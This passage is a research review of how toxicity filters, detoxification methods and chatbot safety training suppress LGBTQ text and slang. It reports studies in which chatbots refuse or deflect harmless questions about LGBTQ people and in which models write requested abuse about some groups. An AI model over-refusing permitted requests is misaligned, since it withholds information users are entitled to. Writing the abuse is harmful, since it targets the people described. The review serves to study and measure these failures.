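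Ten of the twelve lists included at least one neutral term, and a list from Carnegie Mellon University had 14, slightly more than its 13 pejorative terms. "Gay" and "queer" appeared on more of the lists than "whores" did, but no list had more than 15 of the 28 pejorative terms. Ramesh and colleagues object that such lists mix up the targets of abuse with the words people use to abuse them. They accept that there is a reason to list a group's neutral names when searching for posts about the group to check for abuse. The same list becomes a problem when a developer uses it to delete text automatically. Four of the lists came with no explanation of how the words were chosen.

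### Filters that don't look for toxicity

A filter can remove LGBTQ content without looking for offensive text. The DataComp project supplies captioned pictures for training image models. Its makers collected 12.8 billion picture-caption pairs from the web and filtered them with CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts pictures and text into lists of numbers so that a program can measure how well they match. They kept the 30% of pairs that matched best, assuming the rest had poor captions.

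In *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), Hong, Kohno and colleagues repeated this filtering step on a subset of 12.8 million pairs and searched the captions for the identity terms that Dodge and colleagues had used. Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian", "bisexual" and "transgender" passed the filter at much lower rates than captions with other identity terms. CLIP is not a toxicity classifier, so the usual explanation does not apply directly. A caption that describes someone as bisexual may match its picture poorly because the picture does not show that fact. Hong and colleagues warn that their result is a correlation, and that websites about different groups may differ in how carefully they caption pictures.

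The CLIP filter had no rule about which subjects to allow, so this isn't overblocking in the strict sense, but the loss to the resulting dataset is the same. A separate filter for sexual material also missed a good deal. In a sample of 400,000 pairs that had passed it, Hong and colleagues found 211 with sexually explicit captions, which suggests 6 to 7 million in the full collection. Eleven of the 211 also passed the CLIP filter.

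Developers of text models use similar "quality" filters, which keep pages that resemble a trusted source such as Wikipedia. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, notes that such filters tend to favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas. They can also remove far more text than toxicity filters do. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters over web pages from August 2024 and counted how many sentences naming a known person each filter removed. Perspective removed about 0.1% of them. The C4 word list removed 2.3% of those naming Western men and 4.2% of those naming Western women. A quality filter that compared pages with text linked from Reddit removed 45% of those naming Western men and 33% of those naming Western women.

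Stranisci and Hardmeier grouped people by gender and origin, not sexuality, so their test does not show what these filters do to LGBTQ text. Such effects are hard to study in commercial models because technical reports often say little about filtering. Of the 55 reports they surveyed, those on GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2 did not mention filtering harmful training data, and many others covered it in a sentence or two. C4 became the standard example partly because anyone can download it both with and without the blocklist.

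The closest recent study to the C4 test is *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of training-data filters and of the guardrails that screen chatbots. Both flagged mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans significantly too often. Human judges would have kept 88.5% of the content that the training-data filters flagged. This figure isn't comparable with the much lower harmless share in Dodge and colleagues' sample, because it covers flagged text about all groups and because judges may keep text that is mildly offensive. Still, it suggests that replacing word lists with classifiers has not solved the problem.

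### Queer slang and the Dolma filter

Most tests of toxicity filters use identity terms or slurs, but queer slang contains many other expressions. *SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann et al., 2025) collects 3,405 sentences containing more than 500 slang terms, taken from Reddit, podcasts, and film and television subtitles. Annotators on the team had labelled every sentence harmless. Thirty-three volunteers, cis and trans people of various sexualities, then checked some of the sentences, and their agreement with the lead annotator about harm was moderate to high.

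The researchers ran two classifiers on these sentences with a threshold of 0.5. One is part of the filtering pipeline for Dolma, an open dataset used to train the OLMo language models. It marked 7.81% of the sentences (about 266) as toxic. The other, a version of the HateBERT model trained to detect implicit hate, marked 31.16% (about 1,061). Since all the sentences were harmless, these are false-positive rates.

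Sentences with reclaimed slurs scored highest, but some ordinary drag expressions, such as "throw shade" and "drag family", scored as high. Another example is an adjective that means "very good" in queer slang. Veloso and colleagues suspect that the classifiers respond to the misogynistic slur it contains. Dolma's classifier gave its highest scores to gay men's slang, while HateBERT gave its highest scores to bisexual women's slang.

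The dataset contains no abuse, so the test can't measure how much abuse each classifier misses. HateBERT's much higher rate therefore doesn't show that it is the worse classifier overall, since a model that is better at detecting implicit hate may also raise more false alarms. Even at Dolma's 7.81% rate, a filter applied to billions of sentences will steadily remove ones that use this slang.

### Perplexity

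To find out whether filtering or detoxification has made a model worse at some kind of language, researchers usually measure perplexity. They give the model a real text and record the probability it assigned to each token before seeing it. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the n tokens, then:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n)

A model that gave every token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, the same as choosing at random among ten equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. The expression inside the brackets, including the minus sign, is the model's average loss, so a rise of 0.7 in loss roughly doubles the perplexity.

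A detoxified model should have high perplexity on toxic text, because the aim is to make such text unlikely. Its perplexity on harmless text should be the same as before detoxification.

### Four ways to detoxify GPT-2

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four detoxification methods on a medium-sized version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019). All four used Civil Comments, the collection of labelled reader comments from the previous section.

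The simplest method is to keep training the model on comments that people have labelled non-toxic. Neural networks tend to forget what they are no longer trained on, so this is meant to make the model forget how to produce abusive text.

A second method, called PPLM (for "plug and play language models"), steers the model as it writes, without retraining it. The researchers first train a small toxicity classifier on the model's hidden states, the internal numbers the model uses to compute the next token. At each step, PPLM calculates a small change to those numbers that would lower the classifier's toxicity estimate, and makes that change before the model chooses a token.

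GeDi also steers the model as it generates text, but it uses a smaller language model trained on non-toxic text. It combines the two models' probabilities for each possible next token, so tokens to which the smaller model gives a low probability become less likely in the output. A setting controls how much weight the smaller model has.

With output filtering, the model writes ten continuations as it normally would, a classifier scores them, and the user sees only the least toxic.

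Crowdworkers found the output of all four methods less toxic than that of the original GPT-2, although output filtering often failed on toxic prompts because none of the ten continuations was clean. To measure the methods' side effects, Xu and colleagues used several sets of tweets, including one of harmless tweets in "White-Aligned English", the variety associated with white Americans, and another of 1,000 harmless tweets with a minority identity term.

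PPLM multiplied GPT-2's perplexity by 2.1 on the first set and by 4.3 on the second, the tweets with identity terms. The mismatch between reader comments and tweets probably explains part of the increase on both sets, but it would not explain why the factor was about twice as large for tweets with identity terms. Fourteen of the 26 identity terms were LGBTQ words, such as "gay", "trans" and "non-binary", and the rest were ethnic or religious. The study gives no separate figure for LGBTQ text.

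The gap also widened as the researchers made detoxification stronger. For example, the original model's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on White-Aligned English. With GeDi at the strongest setting tested, it was almost 400 times as high. Much queer slang comes from Black drag and trans communities, so a model that gets worse at African American English is likely to get worse at some queer slang too.

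The test may understate how badly detoxification affects LGBTQ text. Xu and colleagues used Perspective to remove toxic tweets from the set with identity terms, but Perspective overestimates the toxicity of harmless sentences about gay people. It may therefore have removed the tweets that detoxification was most likely to affect.

### Filtering the training data of a larger model

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) trained a language model on C4, from which the blocklist had already removed many pages. The model had 1.4 billion parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training. They then trained new versions from scratch after also removing every page with a Perspective score above a threshold of 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. The strictest threshold left only 22% of the pages.

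They also tried PPLM and an output filter that generated up to four continuations and stopped at the first one that a separate classifier scored below 0.01. To measure toxicity, they had each model continue each prompt in a large set 25 times and counted how often at least one of the 25 continuations scored above 0.5 on Perspective.

| Model | After toxic prompts | After non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
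| Standard | 87% | 44% |
| Training pages above 0.2 removed | 63% | 28% |
| Training pages above 0.05 removed | 41% | 17% |
| PPLM only | 76% | 25% |
| Output filter only | 31% | 5% |
| Strictest training filter, PPLM and output filter | 8% | 1% |

Human raters also found the detoxified models' output less toxic, so the reduction was not just an effect of using Perspective both to filter and to score. But the model trained with the strictest filter predicted C4 text only about as well as one with less than a third as many parameters. Its loss rose by 0.17 on the least toxic documents (about 19% higher perplexity) and by 0.9 on the most toxic (nearly two and a half times the perplexity).

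Welbl and colleagues compared the change in loss across groups only by gender, ethnicity and dialect. Loss rose more for text about actresses than about actors, for text about Hispanic Americans than about European Americans, and for tweets in African American English than in White-Aligned English. They did not run this test on text about LGBTQ people.

Their one LGBTQ figure concerns the output that Perspective still flagged after training. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the standard model's flagged continuations, compared with 0.7% of all its continuations. For the model with the strictest training filter, it appeared in 30.2% of flagged continuations. Much of the plainly abusive output had gone, so harmless mentions of gay people probably made up more of what was still flagged. The increase does not mean that the filtered model wrote about gay people more often. When one of the researchers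 read 50 continuations as a rough check, 32% were false alarms, 34% were toxic and the rest were unclear. A developer who kept tightening the filter to lower the score further would partly be training the model not to mention gay people, a circularity discussed in a later section.

### When perplexity misses the damage

The output filter in the table reduced toxicity more than the strictest training filter did and barely changed the model's loss. But Welbl and colleagues show that a filter can do harm even when it barely increases the loss.

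In a simplified version of the filter, the model writes a document and the filter accepts or rejects it, but always accepts at least a small fraction, ε, of the documents it would otherwise reject. Filtering can then reduce a document's probability to no less than ε times its original value, so the average loss per token for a document of n tokens can rise by at most −ln(ε) ÷ n. Suppose a filter rejects all but one in 100 million texts about gay people. For a 500-token document, the loss per token rises by at most 18.4 ÷ 500, or about 0.04. Perplexity, the usual measure, therefore rises by less than 4%, even though users would almost never see the model write about gay people.

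A large increase in perplexity on LGBTQ text is good evidence of damage, but a small increase is only weak evidence against it.

Output filtering has the advantage of leaving the underlying model unchanged, which matters because a model has to read text as well as write it. Welbl and colleagues think a language model shouldn't produce reclaimed slurs, since it belongs to no group that could reclaim them, although they accept that some applications would need an exception. That rule is defensible for what a chatbot writes, but a model used to summarise or moderate a discussion on a queer forum needs to have learned how people there use those words.

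Filtering the training data can also make a model worse at recognising abuse. When Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind trained a toxicity classifier on the hidden states of their strictly filtered model, its F1 score was 0.73, compared with 0.78 for the standard model. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, a 2024 study by Longpre and colleagues also found that removing toxic text from training data weakened models' ability to classify toxicity. The drop at DeepMind was modest, but a platform that later used the filtered model as a moderator could miss more abuse, even though the filter was meant to protect people from it.

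### Is there a method without the cost?

No published study appears to have repeated the 2021 experiments on a current model, training it with and without a toxicity filter and comparing the results on LGBTQ text. No one has shown a detoxification method that doesn't worsen a model's performance on such text. Welbl and colleagues thought less biased classifiers might avoid this trade-off, but the SLAyiNG results and the 2026 audit suggest that classifiers have not yet improved in this way.

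The most promising recent experiment added training text instead of removing it. Veloso and colleagues continued training OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on their harmless sentences containing queer slang. The model got better at predicting queer slang, as expected after training on that dataset. More usefully, its bias score fell for every LGBTQ group on WinoQueer, a separate test of anti-queer stereotypes written with community input. They didn't measure whether the model's output became more or less toxic, so the experiment doesn't show that this approach could replace detoxification.

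They had tried it because, among models trained on 25 different mixtures of data, those with less anti-queer bias tended to be worse at predicting queer slang. Their explanation is that much of the web text containing queer slang is hostile or written by outsiders, so a model trained on less of it learns fewer stereotypes but also less slang. This is plausible, but the correlation was only −0.34, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.67 to 0.07, so it could be due to chance.

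It is also unclear which filters remove slang from training data. The SLAyiNG paper suggests in an appendix that quality filters may play a larger role than toxicity classifiers, which would fit Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, where quality filters removed a large share of text. If so, a less biased toxicity classifier would solve only part of the problem. Stranisci and Hardmeier also note that most research on harmful output has moved to the stage after initial training, when developers teach a model how to respond to users and which requests to refuse.

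## Chatbots that refuse requests about LGBTQ people

A chatbot is overblocking if it refuses to explain the history of lesbian bars when its rules allow the subject. It may give the same stock apology when it follows its rules and refuses to write a joke mocking lesbians, so a refusal rate means little unless one knows what users asked for. Some replies fall between an answer and a refusal. The chatbot may comply but add a warning, or make general remarks about respect without answering the question.

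### How a chatbot learns to refuse

A newly trained language model continues whatever text it receives and rarely refuses anything. Developers then train it on sample conversations, including some in which an assistant declines a harmful request. Later, they compare replies to the same request and adjust the model to make the better one more likely. If the better reply to a hostile request is usually a refusal, the model learns to refuse similar requests. It can mistakenly learn to react to a word instead of the hostility, much as toxicity classifiers did with "gay". If most of the training requests that mention trans people are hostile, the word "transgender" may make a refusal more likely.

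Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, tested one model, a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo, after each of these stages with 29 survey questions about sensitive subjects such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance. It refused 9% of the time after training on sample conversations, 19% after training on pairs of replies and 36% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The answers it did give were slightly more accurate at the end than at the start. In another experiment, the researchers moved the refusal rate from 0% to 100% by adjusting the strength of an internal pattern associated with refusal. At least for these questions, the model's refusals seem largely separate from whether it knows the answer.

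A refusal can also come from a separate filter, such as a guard model, which replaces the chatbot's reply with a stock message. The user usually can't tell whether the chatbot or the filter refused. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) sent requests for harmful text to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, first with its adjustable filters off and then with them set to block only content that was very likely to be harmful. The mix of replies hardly changed, so most of the refusals in that test came from the model's own training. A stricter filter setting might have changed the replies more.

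### Abuse that a model will write about some groups

Khorramrouz and Levy studied whether chatbots refuse to write abuse about every group equally often. They took 800 requests for harmful text and replaced the target with each of 41 groups, including five genders and five sexual orientations. Besides Gemini, they tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. They sorted the replies into refusals, compliance and "partial refusals", which supply the harmful text but add a disclaimer or ethical remarks.

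Llama and Gemini complied least often when the target was trans men or trans women, and most often when it was men or women in general. GPT-4o showed no significant difference between genders. All three models complied most often when the target was heterosexual people, but the sexual orientation for which they complied least often varied by model.

The study's counts also show how many of the 800 requests each model refused outright whichever group was the target.

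| Model | Refused for all five genders | Refused for all five sexual orientations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 644 (81%) | 407 (51%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 301 (38%) | 455 (57%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, filters off | 494 (62%) | 643 (80%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, filters on | 515 (64%) | 597 (75%) |

For the remaining requests, the model wrote at least some of the harmful text about at least one group. Llama did this for more than six in ten of the requests about gender. Some of the inconsistency is chance, because chatbots vary their replies at random and the researchers sent each request only once. But chance is unlikely to explain why heterosexual people came last in every model.

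If a developer's rules forbid attacks on people for their sexual orientation, they presumably cover straight people too, and the models were underblocking. Abuse of trans people may do more damage, which is a reasonable argument for making it a priority, but that doesn't justify writing the abuse about anyone else. A hostile user can also adapt text about one group to attack another.

Khorramrouz and Levy recommend that models judge the content and intent of a request rather than react to the name of the group. Reacting to the name could lead to overblocking, since a model that refuses a request partly because it contains "transgender women" may also refuse a harmless request containing those words. The study can't show whether this happens because it used only requests that were meant to be harmful.

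Some of the refusals are still debatable. One template is a request for a dialogue in which characters belittle a group and express prejudice towards it. A novelist writing about a bullied trans teenager might well need such a dialogue.

### Questions about public opinion

The study by Zahraei and colleagues comes closer to measuring refusals of harmless requests. They gave 26 models 864 questions from two opinion surveys and compared the answers with those of people in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. The fully trained models refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of harmless ones, such as how important family is.

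LGBTQ topics had the highest refusal rate of any subject, at 42%, compared with 27% for domestic violence, 22% for gender equality and 7% for racial and ethnic tolerance. But only three of the questions were about LGBTQ topics. These rates also come from prompts that told the model to imagine being a person from a particular country, which tended to produce more refusals than asking how an average person there would respond.

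The researchers describe the models' answers on LGBTQ topics as reasonably accurate, but their own figures make this doubtful. They scored each answer as

accuracy = 1 − |model's answer − survey average| ÷ length of the scale

so that 1 is a perfect match. The LGBTQ questions averaged 0.58. On a question with answers from 1 to 10, that would mean missing the survey average by almost four points. Gender equality also averaged 0.58, and the researchers say that the models answered those questions badly. Domestic violence, by contrast, averaged 0.84. Two of the three LGBTQ questions did meet the study's criteria for knowledge that a model has but holds back, so the third may have dragged the average down.

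The evidence for withheld knowledge is somewhat stronger across all 29 sensitive questions together. When a model refused, the researchers inferred an answer from the probabilities it had given to each option just before refusing. These inferred answers scored 0.718 for accuracy, compared with 0.690 for the answers models gave when they didn't refuse. The gap is small, and the measure is noisy for any single question. Reversing the order of the answer options for one model changed the scores for individual questions by 0.147 on average.

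Whether these refusals count as overblocking depends on how one reads the prompt. When told to imagine being Libyan, a version of OLMo refused to say how justifiable homosexuality is. When asked what an average Libyan would say, it answered 1 out of 10, close to the survey average of 1.1. A developer might not want a chatbot to condemn homosexuality in the first person, even in a role. But a gay traveller deciding whether to visit Libya needs to know what people there think, and a refusal withholds information that could affect their safety.

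When asked about an average person's views, GPT-5 refused sensitive questions slightly less often than harmless ones, and it had the highest accuracy on sensitive questions of any model in the study. Safety training therefore doesn't inevitably cause high refusal rates on these topics.

### Queer slang and heteronormative wording

Users may also get a colder reply rather than a refusal. In *Guardrails, not Guidance*, a paper from the Queer in AI workshop, Tint (2025) measured the emotional tone of replies from seven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and several versions of Llama and Gemma. A classifier scored each reply for 28 labels, such as joy, disapproval and neutrality.

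The first experiments concerned heteronormative language, which treats straight relationships and conventional gender roles as the norm. Tint used 500 social media posts, half of them heteronormative, and 1,398 pairs of Quora questions that asked the same thing in more and less heteronormative words. In the paired test, six of the seven models gave more neutral replies to the more heteronormative wording. Some of these replies were guarded or corrective. When someone asked whether transgender people would be the same if society reversed its gender roles, Llama 2's reply began with a statement that it had no opinions and could not endorse discrimination. This looks like a deflection, because the question is clumsy but not hostile.

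Tint attributes the flatter tone to safety training, which is only one possible cause. Tint used GPT-4o to label which wording was more heteronormative, and the labels seem loose. For example, the paper presents a refusal to explain why people hate Hillary Clinton as a guarded reply to a heteronormative question.

For the slang experiment, Tint collected 57 queer slang terms and used a language model to place them in a mathematical space where texts with similar meanings are close together. Tint then took 500 random pairs of Quora questions, measured how far each question was from the slang terms, and compared this with the tone of the replies. Questions closer to the slang drew more negative and less positive replies from all seven models, with more disapproval and less approval. (The caption of the results table gives the opposite direction, but the text fits the way Tint defined distance.)

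This is weak evidence that chatbots disapprove of queer slang. Tint did not select questions that contained any, and a question about dating or gender may be close to the slang terms because of its subject. A reply can also express disapproval of the user's bullies rather than of the user. Tint acknowledges that the models may have been reacting to informal language in general, since there was no comparison with other kinds of slang. The results were consistent across models, but a better test would ask a chatbot the same question with and without the slang.

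None of these three studies gives a false-positive rate for ordinary requests that mention LGBTQ people, and most of the models are now old. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

### What OpenAI's rules allow

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave, though they may not always do so. The stated goals include preventing serious harm and protecting OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm". The second goal may encourage particular caution about slurs, because a screenshot of a chatbot using one is embarrassing even if the user had a good reason to ask.

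*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises OpenAI's rules for its models as of February 2025. One rule was to avoid "hateful content directed at protected groups", and another was not to engage in abuse. Both were platform rules, the highest level. OpenAI renamed that level "root" in September 2025, and nobody can override root rules in a conversation. If both rules are still at that level, a company that builds a drag-themed chatbot on an OpenAI model can't switch them off.

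The rules also distinguish writing new text from transforming text that a user supplies, such as by translating or summarising it. Of the restricted content that thezvi lists, only sexual content involving minors is banned in both cases. Models may transform sensitive personal data, erotica and gore, and may write erotica or gore in appropriate contexts.

OpenAI has updated the document several times since then, most recently in August 2026, and its summaries of the updates mention no change to the rule on hateful content. In the September 2025 update, the company adopted "safe completion" as its style of refusal, which it expected to make replies near a safety boundary more helpful and transparent. A user who asks for something partly objectionable should therefore be more likely to get the acceptable part, with an explanation of what is missing.

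### Four requests

Suppose a parent sees the f-word in a child's messages and asks a chatbot what it means. A definition is neither hateful nor directed at anyone, so a refusal would be overblocking. A good answer would explain that the word is an insult for gay men, that some gay men use it among themselves, and that the meaning of the messages depends on who sent them. The chatbot could explain this without repeating the word, unless the user doesn't know which word "the f-word" stands for.

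Translating a post in which a lesbian uses a reclaimed slur for herself should also be acceptable, since the user supplies the text, but translating it well is harder. A neutral word such as "lesbian" loses the defiance, while the nearest slur in the other language may have no reclaimed use and make the writer seem to hate herself. The best reply would probably give a translation with a short note on the tone. Even if a chatbot doesn't refuse, it misrepresents what she wrote if it tones the post down without saying so.

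The third request is for dialogue in which a drag performer trades insults with a friend backstage. Affectionate banter between two fictional characters doesn't seem hateful, but the request may be worded much like the template about characters who belittle a group. A chatbot should look at who is speaking to whom and what the scene is for, and here it should write the scene. It could reasonably leave out slurs unless the user wants them. OpenAI's rules for users under 18 are stricter and include refusing sexualised roleplay, so a teenager might get a tamer scene or a refusal if the banter is bawdy and the chatbot plays one of the parts.

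The last user wants an insult to send to a trans woman. If the insult is meant to attack her for being trans, the rule against hateful content forbids it, and the chatbot should refuse whatever reason the user gives. But the user may only want to tease a friend about always being late. The rule on protected groups doesn't cover a joke about lateness, and the rule against abuse shouldn't cover friendly teasing. If a chatbot writes this joke about a friend who isn't trans but refuses to write it about a trans friend, it is refusing because of the word "trans".

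### GLAAD's recommendations

*Build for Everyone* (2026), a report by the American LGBTQ advocacy organisation GLAAD, makes five recommendations to AI companies: represent LGBTQ people accurately in training data, check that AI agents don't discriminate when they act for users, keep people involved in moderation, protect private data, and work with outside experts and LGBTQ organisations. The recommendation on moderation also calls for continually updating tools to catch new slurs, coded insults and coordinated false reports without suppressing legitimate LGBTQ expression.

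GLAAD also wants human reviewers to make the final decision where harm is possible. This is practical for a platform that removes posts, but people can't review every reply from a chatbot that answers within seconds. For chatbots, the more useful advice is to test for harms to specific groups before release and to involve LGBTQ organisations while the product can still change.

The report's main chatbot example is one of underblocking. In April 2025, GLAAD asked Meta's Llama 4 about "unwanted same-sex attraction", and the model listed conversion therapy among the approaches that some people explore. All the major American medical and mental health organisations condemn conversion therapy, which attempts to change someone's sexual orientation or gender identity, and Meta's own platform policies prohibit content that promotes it. Promoters of the practice often use the phrase "unwanted same-sex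 attraction", but according to GLAAD, LGBTQ people who are struggling with their identity also commonly ask about it. A filter that blocked every question containing the phrase would have prevented Llama's suggestion, but it would also have kept accurate information from people who needed it.

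## Tests of whether models recognise reclaimed slurs

To test whether a model recognises a reclaimed slur, researchers need texts that use the same word but differ in author or purpose. Two projects have built such tests for LGBTQ slurs. QueerReclaimLex, which Dorn and colleagues published in 2024, contains English tweets that annotators judged twice, once for each of two imagined authors. MultiPRIDE, a research competition held in 2026, used real posts in Italian, Spanish and English.

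### How QueerReclaimLex works

Dorn and colleagues started with 3 million tweets by about 3,000 users with non-binary pronouns in their profiles. They picked tweets that seemed to use a slur harmlessly but that Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, had scored as highly toxic. They turned these into 109 templates and filled the blank in each with eight slurs in turn, including "queer", the f-word and several slurs for trans people.

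The tweets are more natural than Dixon and colleagues' five-word test sentences, though swapping terms can make them less so. One user wished for "another queer coworker", which sounds very different when a slur for trans women replaces "queer".

Six transgender and non-binary annotators, recruited through the organisation Queer in AI, judged whether the texts were harmful. Each text went to two annotators, who judged it twice. They found 15.5% of the texts harmful if the author was in-group and 82.4% if the author was out-group.

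Annotators were more likely to judge in-group texts harmful when the author applied the slur to somebody else. For out-group authors, they were more lenient about quotation, counter-speech, memories of being called a slur, and discussions of the word or of identity, but they were also less sure about these cases.

The annotators' instructions partly explain the gap between 15.5% and 82.4%. The researchers gave them a list of eleven kinds of harm, and nine of these, including pejorative use of a slur and negative stereotyping, counted only if the author was an outsider. The other two, which also applied to in-group authors, were making someone reasonably fear injury and defending an oppressive system. The annotators may well have reached similar verdicts without this list, but the study can't show that.

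Some of the out-group judgments are also rather artificial. For 464 texts, both annotators agreed that the wording implied an in-group author. In one template, the author says that not everyone in the group can code and that "some of us" are quite stupid. It is hard to say what this sentence would mean if an outsider wrote it. This may be one reason the annotators agreed less often about out-group authors (69.5% of texts) than about in-group authors (83%). Dorn and colleagues dropped 88 texts on which one annotator saw harm and the other saw none.

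### Telling a model who wrote the text

The researchers tested two toxicity classifiers, Detoxify and Perspective, and three language models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA 2 and a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral. The classifiers can only score text, but the language models also take instructions, so the researchers tried three prompts on them. The first gave the definition of harm and the text. The second added a sentence such as "An ingroup member wrote the following post." The third also included four worked examples, each with an author, a post, a harm score and the reasoning behind the score. In one example, a trans person describes a customer who refused to pay for coffee because of who was serving it. The post is given a score of 0, with the explanation that recounting such an incident isn't harmful.

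The table gives each language model's F1, with harmful texts as the target.

| Model | Author | Text only | With author's identity | With identity and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | In-group | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| LLaMA 2 | In-group | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Mistral | In-group | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| GPT-3.5 | Out-group | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| LLaMA 2 | Out-group | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
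| Mistral | Out-group | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

Given only the text, GPT-3.5 caught 97% of the harmful in-group texts, but only 18% of the in-group texts it flagged were harmful. It missed 36% of the harmful out-group texts, and the two classifiers each missed more than half. The models were therefore too strict with in-group authors and too lenient with outsiders, as one would expect of a filter that can't distinguish between them.

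Knowing the author's identity should have helped a great deal. In this dataset, a crude rule that flags every slur from an outsider and none from an insider would agree with the annotators more than eight times in ten, without reading the text at all. Yet the extra sentence left LLaMA 2 and Mistral no better on in-group texts, and GPT-3.5 only somewhat better. It did more to make GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 stricter with outsiders. (The paper's conclusion says that F1 fell by 19.8% on average when models knew the author was in-group, but its own table shows no such fall.)

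The high out-group F1 scores are less impressive than they look because most of the out-group texts are harmful. A filter that flagged everything would score about 0.90 on them, higher than any model scored with any prompt. On the in-group texts, the same filter would score about 0.27, only slightly below the language models' scores when they were given only the text.

The four worked examples evidently changed how strict the models were, though not always for the better. The largest gain was for in-group authors, where LLaMA 2's precision rose from 18% with identity alone to 40%. Six in ten of the texts it flagged were still harmless, and the share of harmful texts it missed rose from 8% to 22%. On out-group texts, GPT-3.5 went from missing 20% of harmful texts to missing 47%. Mistral got worse on in-group texts and better on out-group ones.

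Dorn and colleagues also scored the models on just the 464 texts that imply an in-group author. The highest F1 with any prompt was 0.24, although a model that uses context should do best on these texts, since the clue is in the sentence. However, harmful texts are very rare in this subset, so a few false alarms can sharply lower F1. The false-positive rates, reconstructed in a later section, are a better guide.

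### How much depends on the slur

Because the slurs rotate through the same templates, Dorn and colleagues could estimate how far each model's score depended on which slur was in the text. They fitted a linear regression:

harm score = β₀ + β₁ × (slur 1 is present) + β₂ × (slur 2 is present) + … + error

Each bracket is 1 if the text contains that slur and 0 if it doesn't. The regression leaves out one slur as the point of comparison. It uses no other information about the text, so its R², the share of the variation in scores that it accounts for, measures how much the choice of slur explains by itself.

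The choice of word explained at most 5% of the variation (R²) in the annotators' judgments, but at least 19% of the variation in the three language models' scores with the text-only prompt. Most of the variation in the models' scores remained unexplained. All three models gave their highest scores to texts with the f-word or one of two slurs for trans people.

R² fell as the prompts supplied more context, which Dorn and colleagues interpret as the models taking more account of how the slur was used. They may be right, but R² would also fall if a model, with no understanding of usage, gave every in-group text the same low score and every out-group text the same high one. Mistral's R² fell even though its in-group F1 did not improve.

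The regression also can't measure how much a slur raises the score compared with a neutral word, because every text contains a slur. The researchers say they would therefore like to run the templates with words such as "gay".

### What QueerReclaimLex can't measure

The results don't show how often these models would flag ordinary posts by queer users. The researchers chose source tweets that Detoxify had already scored as toxic, so it was bound to do badly on texts close to the originals. Perspective probably did worse too, because Detoxify was trained on data that Jigsaw, Perspective's developer, had released for public competitions. A random sample of tweets with slurs would probably have contained more easy cases.

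The results are also weak evidence about real abuse. The "harmful" out-group texts are tweets by non-binary users attributed to an imagined outsider, and someone who sets out to abuse trans people writes different things. Two of the six annotators labelled each text, and a different pair might have chosen different labels for many of them.

Developers have since replaced all three language models. Chance and Chang ran a similar experiment on somewhat newer ones, using 300 English posts with the f-word, the b-word or the n-word. Their longer prompt defined reclaimed and derogatory use and told the model to assume an in-group author. It raised F1 for GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 2 but lowered it for Llama 3. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would be right about 59% of the time. Among the general-purpose models, only GPT-4o with the longer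 prompt did better. The models used the wording of the definitions to justify both "reclaimed" and "derogatory" verdicts, so a fluent explanation did not show that a model had applied the definitions well.

### MultiPRIDE

These experiments relied mostly on prompting. MultiPRIDE tested what developers can achieve when they also have labelled examples to train on. Nineteen teams took part in this shared task, a competition in which every team works on the same data. It was part of EVALITA 2026, an evaluation campaign for Italian language technology. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes the data and results.

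The organisers collected 4,983 posts from 2020 to 2022, mostly tweets, with some Reddit posts in English. Each contained a word from a list of LGBTQ-related terms, including slurs and words such as "gay", "queer" and "trans". Five native speakers read each post and judged whether its author was using the term in a reclaimed way, and the majority decided the label. The organisers tried to balance the annotators by gender and by whether they were LGBTQ+. They gave teams 60% of the posts, with labels, for training and kept the rest for the test.

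| | Italian | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,811 | 1,461 | 1,711 |
| Reclaimed | 346 (19%) | 221 (15%) | 147 (9%) |
| Agreement between annotators (alpha) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Author profiles supplied | Yes | Yes | No |
| Organisers' baseline, macro F1 | 0.873 | 0.700 | 0.576 |
| Best system using text only, macro F1 | 0.898 | 0.778 | 0.642 |
| Reclaimed posts that system found | 110 of 139 | 52 of 88 | 22 of 59 |
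| Other posts it called reclaimed | 15 of 586 | 28 of 497 | 45 of 626 |
| Best system using profiles, macro F1 | 0.902 | 0.738 | – |

(Alpha is Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles Cohen's kappa but works for more than two annotators. The counts of posts follow from the published precision and recall.)

The English macro F1 score of 0.642 is worse than it sounds, because a program that never answered "reclaimed" would score about 0.48 by being right about nine posts in ten. The best English system missed 37 of the 59 reclaimed posts, and two thirds of the posts it called reclaimed were not. A platform that used it to decide which slurs to leave up would still remove most of the reclaimed ones.

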